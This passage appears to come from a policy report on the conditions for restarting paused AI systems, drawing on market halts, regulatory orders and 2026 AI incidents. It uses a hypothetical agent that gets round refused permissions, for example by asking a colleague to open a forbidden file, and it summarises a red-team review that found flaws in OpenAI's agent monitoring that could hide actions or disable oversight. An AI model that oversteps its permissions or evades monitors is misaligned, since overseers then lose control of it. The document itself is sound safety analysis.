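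A benchmark that existed before the failure is also harder for a developer to tailor to its remedy, provided that the questions stay private. A developer that writes its own test after an incident knows what its remedy can do, and may choose situations in which the remedy works, even without meaning to. OpenAI responded to the SWE-bench audits by calling for more benchmarks with tasks written from scratch and kept private.

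A benchmark can be informative if it tests the behaviour that led to the pause. After allowing for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks in a separate test. Some agreement was likely because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. With only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Still, if an agent was paused for carrying out harmful requests, its AgentHarm result would be relevant to the restart. The result would be of little help if the agent had instead bypassed a refused permission on its own initiative.

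General benchmarks can also serve as regression tests, because a large drop in the score after a repair is a good reason to investigate before restarting.

### When a score may count

A benchmark score can support a restart if it meets all of these conditions:

- The benchmark includes the trigger situation often enough to detect a change.
- Nobody used its tasks to build or select the remedy.
- The unrepaired system fails on it at roughly the rate seen in real use.
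- The developer reports the result for the trigger situation separately from the average.

The original SWE-bench was designed around something like the third condition. Its tests must fail on the unrepaired code before they count as evidence that the repair works. AI developers apply the same principle to behaviour when they run the unrepaired system as a control.

Suppose an outside firm has a private benchmark of 1,000 office tasks, 300 of which include a refused permission. The unrepaired agent fails 15 of the 300 and the repaired agent fails one. The second result gives 95% confidence that the repaired agent fails after fewer than about 1.6% of refusals, which is less than a third of the original 5%. The company could add this result to the evidence its restart conditions already require from held-out variants and attacks on the filter.

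The overall score would be much harder to interpret. The repair would raise this average by only 1.4 percentage points, and if the agent had also become slightly worse at sorting mail, the average might not rise at all. A reader who saw only the average could conclude that the repair had failed.

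## What elapsed time can and cannot show

A system produces no new evidence about its behaviour while it is off. If an agent is switched off for 90 days, it will have no failures on record for those days, whether or not anyone has repaired it. A condition such as "no failures in the last 30 days" is therefore useful only if the agent was running on those days and someone was monitoring it.

During a pause, investigators can read logs, engineers can build and test a remedy, and a government can write a rule. These results come from work, not from elapsed time, so the person deciding on a restart can ask to see the work.

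### Quiet periods after a partial restart

A company may let a paused system resume some of its work and treat a period without failures as evidence that it is safe. Because the system is running, this period does provide evidence, but how much depends on how often the system encounters the trigger situation.

The unrepaired agent fails in 0.02% of ordinary sessions. The chance that it gets through 2,000 of them without a failure is:

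(1 − 0.0002)^2,000 = about 67%

For 15,000 sessions, the chance falls to about 5%.

An agent that handles 500 sessions a day handles 15,000 in 30 days, while one that has returned only to a small office might handle 2,000 in the same period. Under a 30-day condition, the two records count equally, although an unrepaired agent would usually pass in the small office.

Counting sessions is better than counting days, but it can still mislead. Suppose the company restricts the agent to tasks for which it already has nearly every permission it needs, so that its 15,000 sessions include about six refusals instead of 60. An unrepaired agent would then have about a 74% chance (0.95^6) of getting through all six without incident.

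The company should therefore end the quiet period after a set number of refusals. Sixty clean refusals would make luck an unlikely explanation. Showing a tenfold improvement takes about 600, however, and at 500 ordinary sessions a day the agent would need 300 days to encounter that many.

These figures are also correct only if the company notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, an unrepaired agent would have about a 22% chance of completing 15,000 sessions with no detected failures. The company found the original 12 failures by reviewing its records, and it should review the records of the quiet period just as thoroughly.

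### Stock exchange trading halts

US stock exchanges have a rule that ends a pause based only on elapsed time. If the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' shares, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The exchanges introduced such halts in 1988, a year after share prices fell more than 22% in a day. Brady and Glauber had led the presidential commission that proposed them. In *Circuit breakers are doing their job, but don’t close the markets*, they explain that a halt gives traders time to evaluate the situation, shows them how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, and may interrupt a panic. It cannot stop a fall that traders still think is justified once they have calmed down. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, adds that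 a halt gives the clearing house, which processes futures trades, time to catch up and check that its members can pay.

The rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, found that every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that prices soon swung less from second to second. The index still fell further after all four halts, and on 16 March it reached 12.2% below the previous close. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices at first swung more after trading reopened, although the halts also brought in buyers for the hardest-hit stocks and helped to stabilise the market.

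The exchanges have adjusted the length of the halts to what traders need to do. In 1996 they halved the original one- and two-hour halts because better technology let them handle large order imbalances faster. Since October 2020, trading in stock index futures has resumed after ten minutes, which gives stock traders five minutes of new futures prices before shares reopen.

A fixed time suits this problem because it comes from people's fear and lack of information, both of which can change while trading is stopped. An AI model does not change while it is off, although a fixed break might help a company whose staff had been too tired to judge alerts properly.

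### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in its stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The two sides settled, and a federal court approved the terms two months later. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

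Even after five years, Rite Aid would have had to assess the risks to customers in writing and test the system under conditions close to those in its stores before switching the technology back on. The tests had to measure how often the system was wrong and whether the error rate varied with characteristics such as race, sex and age. Rite Aid could not use the system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results were likely to be accurate. It also had to repeat the tests at least every 12 months.

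The FTC's order against Rite Aid is a good model for an AI restart. The ban guaranteed customers a period without the system, while the later conditions dealt with its accuracy. Rite Aid also had to delete the old photographs and any algorithms derived from them, so it could not bring back the same system unchanged. The order's main weakness is that it made Rite Aid responsible for the tests, although the FTC had just accused the company of handling the technology carelessly.

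Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). That was more than three years before the ban was due to end, so nobody will find out how well the conditions would have worked.

### Amazon's halt on police use of Rekognition

In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year. Critics said such software was flawed, especially at analysing Black people's faces. Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year might give Congress enough time to make rules. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not answer questions about whether the halt covered federal agencies.

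By May 2021, Congress had passed no law regulating police use of facial recognition. A lawyer quoted by the ACLU of Washington (2021), a civil liberties group, called the threats "identical" to those of the year before. Amazon extended the halt "until further notice" and, according to Courthouse News, did not elaborate.

Amazon was right not to resume police use just because the year had passed, since its reason for stopping still applied. But the one-year term was only a guess at how long Congress would take to act. When the guess proved wrong, Amazon removed the date and announced no condition to replace it. It could have said, for example, that police use would resume only once a federal law was in force and outside tests had found similarly low error rates for different racial groups.

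### The 2023 call for a six-month halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request did not apply to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

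The letter did not bring about a halt, so after six months there was nothing to restart. Governments had become more active, though. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In it, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, objects that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up.

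The laboratories might have made more progress on safety if they had stopped. They did not stop, and six months was too short for either the laws or the technical fixes. By September the institute was recommending licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe, however long that took.

### The case for time limits

Anyone with a clock can check a time limit. When trading stopped at 12:56:17 on 18 March 2020, the exchanges could announce at once that it would resume at 13:11:17, because nobody had to judge whether the panic had passed.

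A minimum period also helps keep an investigation from being cut short. If a company cannot restart its system for three weeks, it gains little by ending the investigation after one. The period gives the company time to do useful work but doesn't ensure that it will. OpenAI did use its two-week training pause to strengthen its research systems.

Time limits can prevent a ban from continuing through neglect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's stock for up to ten business days when it doubts the information available to investors. A regulator with no such limit could keep a product off the market for months because nobody had reviewed the case.

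Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a period than on a test, because a test would require them to settle what counts as safe and perhaps show each other their methods. However, the 2023 letter proposed a simple period, and companies still did not pause. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. Even with a fixed period, each company may fear that the others will carry on.

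Financial markets deal with this by coordinating halts across stock and futures exchanges because, as Kodres points out, traders who cannot use one market will move to another. This coordination takes practice. In March 2020, the main futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. The MWCB Working Group counted about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

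### The case against them

The main objection to a fixed term is that it rewards waiting. A company that spends 90 days repairing its system restarts on the same day as one that does nothing, and the second company saves the cost of the repair. The rule is also unfair to a company that finds a remedy and proves it works within a week, because that company must still wait the full 90 days.

Setting a restart date creates pressure to meet it, because customers plan around it, managers promise it to investors, and missing it looks like a new failure. The date can also shift the burden of proof. An investigator who finds another problem a few days before it has to argue for an extension, when the company should have to argue for a restart.

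People may also change their behaviour before a pause begins if they can see it coming. In markets, economists call this the magnet effect. Traders rush to sell before a halt stops them, which pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. On 27 October 1997, the first time the exchanges used their halts, trading resumed after 30 minutes, and prices then fell so fast that a second halt closed the market for the day 24 minutes later. Many people in the industry thought the prospect of an early close had added to the selling.

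The evidence from 2020 is disputed. The working group saw no magnet effect, because the index fell past 7% after trading resumed and never reached 13%. Kodres thinks there was one, because prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% threshold. Four halts are too few to settle the question. With AI, a developer that knew a halt on training would begin in June could rush to finish a large run in May and spend less time on its safeguards.

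### Combining time with a remedy

Some trading suspensions combine a waiting period with a review of evidence. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a stock listed on an exchange starts trading again as soon as the suspension ends. For a stock that trades through dealers instead, a dealer must first review current information about the company, and a regulator must normally process the dealer's form before the dealer can publish prices again. If the SEC suspended the stock because investors lacked reliable information, this requirement addresses the original problem. However, once the suspension ends, investors can trade the stock before these steps are complete if nobody has encouraged them to.

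An AI restart rule can use time in three ways without letting time alone end the pause. For the invented agent, the company might set these periods:

| Period | Length | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pause | 21 days | The company may restart the agent if it has met every restart condition |
| Time between reviews | 30 days | The company must justify the pause again in writing, and the agent stays off meanwhile |
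| Life of a test result | 90 days, or until the model, the filter or the agent's permissions change | The company must repeat the test before relying on it |

The minimum should come from an estimate of the work. Suppose each of the 600 test refusals needs a ten-hour session and the company can run 50 sessions at once:

600 × 10 ÷ 50 = 120 hours, or five days

Running the unrepaired agent through the same test takes another five days. If the outside firm needs a week to attack the filter and the judges need four days to go through the results, the total is 21 days.

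The most important choice about the reviews is what happens if nobody carries one out. In that case, a suspension of an exchange-listed stock lapses, whereas a clinical hold on a drug trial continues even if the FDA misses its 30-day deadline for replying. The clinical hold is the better model for an AI system with a known fault that could do serious harm. To protect the operator from reviewers' neglect, each review should state which evidence is still missing, and a missed review should go to someone more senior. Letting the pause lapse is more reasonable if it was only a precaution and investigators have found no fault.

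Test results need an expiry date because the agent's surroundings change. The same agent would probably behave the same way in the same sealed test a year later, but by then the company may have new software and its staff may refuse permissions for different reasons. The company should repeat its tests whenever it knows of such a change, and the expiry date covers changes that nobody recorded. The Rite Aid order allowed up to 12 months between tests. An AI agent probably needs a shorter period, because companies often update these agents and their tools.

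None of these periods changes the restart conditions. The conditions allow the agent at most three attempts to get around a refusal in 600 trials, so an agent that makes four stays off, whether it is day 21 or day 200.

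## Who checks the evidence and who decides

Whether an agent meets a limit of three attempts in 600 trials can depend on who counts the attempts. Suppose the hypothetical agent clearly tries to get round a refusal three times, and in a fourth session asks a colleague to open the forbidden file for it. If that counts as an attempt, the agent stays off. The engineers who built the repair may not count it because they see it as a polite request for help, but the staff whose salaries are in the file may consider it a fourth failure.

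A restart involves four jobs, which different people should do as far as possible:

- building the remedy;
- testing it;
- deciding whether the evidence meets the restart conditions;
- challenging that decision, with enough information to find mistakes and enough authority to get an answer.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing developed the fixes and ran most of the tests, outside experts reviewed the fixes, and the FAA decided whether the plane could fly again. NASA both repaired the Space Shuttle and decided to fly it, but an outside group had assessed the repairs, so there was a record of where they fell short. When OpenAI ended its September 2026 pause, it had developed the fixes, tested them and made the decision itself, and outsiders had too little information to review the fixes.

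### Why one company should not do all four

The company that pays for a pause does not bear all the harm of a bad restart. Suppose the pause costs the invented agent's company $10,000 a day in extra staff time. At 500 sessions a day, the unrepaired agent would fail about once every ten days. If each failure costs the company $40,000 and costs the people whose records it exposes another $200,000, the expected daily losses from restarting without a repair are:

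to the company: 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,000

to everyone: 0.1 × $240,000 = $24,000

The company would save $6,000 a day by switching the faulty agent back on, but everyone together would be $14,000 a day worse off. The saving can influence the decision even if the company's managers are honest, because they may give the repair the benefit of the doubt each time a result is unclear.

An internal audit team reduces the problem if it reports to the board and if the manager responsible for the agent cannot cut its budget. An outside checker is usually better placed, but it may depend on the company for fees, access and future work.

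### What an outside checker needs

The checker needs the incident records to confirm that the company has described the right failure. It also needs the repaired system, with the safeguards that will be in place after the restart, and the unrepaired version for comparison. If the company has deleted the unrepaired version, nobody can show that the test would have caught the original fault.

Whoever checks the evidence also needs time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach with only two days on site at first, and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong,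 overconfident or missing key details.

Finally, the checker must be free to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR disclosed this, but readers could not tell what the team might have changed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that this made it less willing to contest redactions. Some interesting supporting details were removed from the report without any note to readers.

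For a restart, the checker should at least be able to publish which conditions it tested, whether the system met each one, and what it could not examine. A company could still keep the details of an attack secret.

### The METR and Redwood review

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published on 22 October, summarises the exercise. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

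METR found an exploit that could hide hundreds of actions, a possible way for coding agents to gain their users' full permissions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. It estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

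Coverage limits what even an excellent monitor can do. If a monitor caught 90% of the bad sessions it examined, and bad sessions were equally common in the rest of the traffic, it would catch this share of the total:

at 75% coverage: 0.75 × 90% = about 68%

at 94% coverage: 0.94 × 90% = about 85%

A replay of recorded incidents measures how well the monitor detects what it sees, but says nothing about the traffic it never sees.

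The review also shows the difference between finding a fault, reporting a fix and verifying that fix. After the researchers found the flaws, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified this, so OpenAI's statement was evidence that it had made changes, but not that the changes worked.

Verifying a fix, like testing any other remedy, requires a control run and new variants of the original failure. For example, if an agent could avoid a check by continuing to work, testers might see whether it can now avoid the check by handing the task to a second agent. They also need to confirm that every machine is running the patched version, since any that aren't remain exposed.

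The review could not have justified OpenAI's restart on 1 October, because it covered the monitoring system as it was two months before the September incident, and approving a restart was not part of it. The Straits Times reports that the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

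### OpenAI's internal decision route

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a panel of company staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can ask for more information, and the board can reverse them.

This arrangement separates advisers from decision-makers and lets the board challenge the decision. But the advisory group works for the executives it advises, and the committee depends largely on the company for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Restarting training or internal use is not a release, so it is unclear whether the committee could block a restart.

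Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, points out that the nonprofit overseeing the company remained responsible for safety. The campaign calls the July breach the most significant test of that arrangement so far. The committee could show that it works by publishing, after each serious pause, whether it reviewed the restart and whether it asked for changes.

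### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 22 September OpenAI published principles for such work, which include giving a company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the person deciding on a restart should hear about the flaw immediately.

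The right to publish soon became contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

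Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do good work, but Accenture has more to lose from a critical report than an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic would. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves.

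OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on Mother Jones and on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
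| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a broader review of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

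Each of these assessments could produce evidence that helps with a restart, but the assessors have no say in the restart decision. thezvi also points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outside judge of a restart would have to check this by comparing the written conditions with what the company did.

The access is also narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak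 to employees who are not on the approved list.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Every restart review should give reviewers this right, because readers then at least know where evidence is missing, which the July pilot did not guarantee.

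Employees can also challenge a decision if they feel safe doing so. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so the company should list the permitted subjects in writing before a review starts.

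### What auditor provisions cover

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its embedded assessments support this commitment.

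A pledge worded that way does not cover restart decisions. An auditor could assess a company's practices once a year and never see the repair that ended a particular pause. The pledge also lets the company choose its auditor.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a repair that substantially changes a public model could require a new disclosure. SB 53 does not itself require an outside audit before a restart, and a developer can comply by disclosing that outsiders had little involvement. The law's protections for employees who report serious dangers may help more, because those employees are best placed to challenge a bad decision.

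To cover restarts, an audit rule would also have to require a review after a serious failure, access to the unrepaired system, and a published opinion on each restart condition before the activity resumes. The auditor's opinion would still be only as reliable as the tests behind it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from evaluation results beyond the specific settings tested.

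### Whether strict conditions discourage pauses

If ending a pause is difficult, a company may avoid starting one, investigate less, or disclose fewer incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. One was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had itself disclosed, and other developers will have noticed that the disclosure was used against it. METR offered companies in its risk-report pilot a "silent exit option", which suggests that it expected some not to join if leaving would attract publicity.

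If the conditions for restarting apply only when a company announces a pause, a developer could call the same halt "maintenance" and restart whenever it liked. The duty to provide evidence should therefore depend on the failure, whatever the company calls its response. Regulators can also punish a company more heavily for concealing a fault than for a fault it reports promptly.

Companies will still have some reason not to look for failures. Giving outside evaluators access helps because they can find incidents the company missed. Weakening the conditions for restarting would make companies more willing to pause, but the pauses would be less useful, since a company could stop briefly and restart the system with the same fault.

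### Rivals and antitrust law

A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one company would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This argument against pausing alone is weaker when a company suspends one model or activity after a known failure, because its other work can continue and releasing the same fault again would cause its own problems.

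Competitors could reduce the disadvantage by agreeing to pause under the same conditions and restart at the same thresholds, but that might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for it. A promise not to develop or release models looks much like such an agreement.

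Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
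- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies formally agree to pause together, courts may treat the agreement as illegal per se.

The features that would make a joint pause work also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Companies also need to verify that the others have stopped and penalise any that have not.

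A safety justification might not protect the companies even if a court agreed to weigh it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to pauses that prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

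The legally safer course is for developers to publish their own restart tests and let others adopt them independently. But they would then lose the main benefit of an agreement, the assurance that rivals will stop too. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on safety cooperation, and regards legislation as the cleanest solution. If the law required every developer to stop at the same danger level and show the same evidence before restarting, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. He warns against a general antitrust exemption, since companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

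### Delay and trade secrets

Outside review can take longer than the pause itself. The METR and Redwood exercise lasted three weeks, while OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days. A three-week review that began on the day of the incident would have finished about ten days after training resumed.

Much of this delay can be avoided if the checker already knows the system. Evaluators can sign contracts, learn the code and build a test environment before anything goes wrong, then work alongside the repair team. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access, which helped them understand the system before they attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless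 to attackers. Ending the review there would have been faster but would have left that mistake uncorrected. After more analysis, they combined the vulnerabilities with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded in about half of their attempts.

The worry about secrets is also legitimate, because evaluators who see one company's training methods could later work for a rival, and a detailed report could help attackers. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An observer may protect trade secrets but discourage employees from speaking freely, so evaluators should be able to hold some interviews without one.

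In July and August, the researchers worked on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. This arrangement protected the code and still let them find serious flaws. For a restart, the full report should go to whoever decides and to any regulator with authority. The public can receive a shorter version with each redaction marked.

### The burden of proof

The party that wants to restart should have to prove its case. It usually controls the system and the records, and after a known failure nobody can presume the system is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, the pause continues. But when a pause was only precautionary and a proper investigation finds no fault, whoever wants to prolong it should have to give a reason.

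How much proof to demand depends on what could go wrong and on what the pause costs. Suppose the earlier figures apply to an agent that only sorts mail, where each failure costs everyone a total of $240,000. In payroll, a failure would cost $10 million. In either job the pause costs $10,000 a day, a failed repair would leave one failure every ten days, and a successful repair would leave none. The costs of restarting and staying paused are equal when the chance that the repair has failed is:

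mail: $10,000 ÷ (0.1 × $240,000) = about 42%

payroll: $10,000 ÷ (0.1 × $10 million) = 1%

The company would need much stronger evidence before giving the agent access to payroll. Even for mail, it should not restart the agent at 42% if a cheap test could settle the question. Five days of test refusals would cost $50,000 in lost work, about a fifth of the cost of one failure. For harm that nobody can reverse or put a price on, the decision-maker should set a limit directly instead of relying on this calculation.

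A pause can harm users, safety researchers and people who would have benefited from the system. The decision-maker should see an estimate of this harm because it may justify adding testers or allowing a narrower restart, but it cannot justify counting a failed test as a pass.

An emergency exception is defensible when keeping the system off would probably cause serious harm soon and nothing else can prevent it. Similarly, during a clinical hold, the FDA can let patients stay on the suspended drug for their own safety. If a storm cut the company's phone lines and the hypothetical agent were the only way to warn repair crews about live cables, the company could reasonably switch it on to send those warnings.

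Someone who does not stand to profit should approve the emergency exception in writing. Losing customers to a competitor would not qualify as an emergency. The exception should cover only the emergency task, with the filter on and a person watching, and end automatically after a set number of hours. Afterwards, an outside checker should review the full record. An emergency run without problems would not satisfy any of the restart conditions.

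## Restarting in stages and stopping again

An agent that meets its restart conditions has passed tests in a sealed copy of the company's systems, but real work will include situations the testers left out. The company should use a staged restart, in which the agent returns to work in steps, each with limits and a test for moving to the next. If the remedy fails, fewer people are exposed to the fault before someone notices it.

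### Ways to divide a restart

An operator can limit a restart in five ways:

- **User group.** OpenAI planned to open the most advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive security work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- **Task.** The invented agent can sort mail before it handles customer records.
- **Permission.** It can read a record before it may change one, or prepare a payment that a person has to approve.
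- **Volume.** The company can cap the number of sessions a day.
- **Setting.** The operator can allow a system to run in some places or conditions and not in others.

In 2026, Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, divided a restart by where its cars drove. After problems around construction zones, its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

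The company should relax one limit at a time. If it adds new users and new permissions in the same week and the agent fails, it will be hard to tell which change caused the failure. Evidence from one step also may not apply to the next, as when an agent that behaves well sorting mail is moved to payroll.

### How long a step should last

The test for each step should count exposures, meaning occurrences of the trigger situation. Suppose the agent returns at 1,000 sessions a day. Refusals occur in 0.4% of sessions, or about four a day, and an unrepaired agent misbehaves after 5% of them. The chance that it gets through 59 refusals without a failure is:

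0.95^59 = about 5%

If the repair has done nothing, 59 exposures therefore give the company a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The time this takes depends on the volume:

1,000 sessions a day: 59 ÷ 4 = about 15 days

10,000 sessions a day: 59 ÷ 40 = about a day and a half

Refusals arrive unevenly, so the step should end after the 59th refusal and not on the 15th day.

A higher volume produces evidence faster, but it also produces more failures before anyone can react. At 10,000 sessions a day, an unrepaired agent with no working filter would fail about twice a day. If staff review the records two days late, about four more failures would occur before they saw the first. The company can use the delay to set a cap. If it will accept one further failure during those two days, the limit is:

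1 ÷ (0.0002 × 2) = 2,500 sessions a day

Reviewing the records within one day would double the cap.

The company can also create exposures by refusing permissions that it would normally grant. Twenty extra refusals a day would cut the 15 days to two and a half, but would leave some work unfinished. The extra refusals have to look like real ones, or the agent may learn to recognise them.

If the company requires 59 clean refusals, an agent that has improved tenfold would still fail about 26% of the time, because it makes an attempt after 0.5% of refusals. Allowing one attempt would lower that failure rate to about 8%, but the company would then need 93 refusals to keep the same protection against an unrepaired agent. Collecting 93 refusals takes about 23 days at 1,000 sessions a day.

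The company might use these steps, with the filter switched on throughout:

| Step | Work allowed | Sessions a day | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail for one office | 1,000 | At most one attempt to get round 93 refusals |
| 2 | Mail for the whole company | 10,000 | At most three attempts in 600 refusals |
| 3 | Reading customer records | 1,000 | At most one attempt in 93 refusals that involve those records |
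| 4 | Payroll, with a person approving every payment | As needed | Separate restart conditions, written for payroll |

The second step can reasonably allow a higher volume because the first has made it unlikely that the agent still fails after 5% of refusals. The second step takes about 15 days and holds the agent, in real work, to the same limit it met in the sealed test. At every step, a forbidden action that takes effect stops the agent, whatever the count.

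### OpenAI's pause of July and August 2026

OpenAI also restarted its research in stages after the Hugging Face breach, though it did not publish the steps in advance. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI reports that it restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then went through its research jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes.

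The company also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it decided it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

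Under one of the new rules, OpenAI expected its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity again if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

The public evidence differed from one restart to the next:

| What restarted | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Individual workloads, July and August | A description of the new controls, without a list of workloads or test results |
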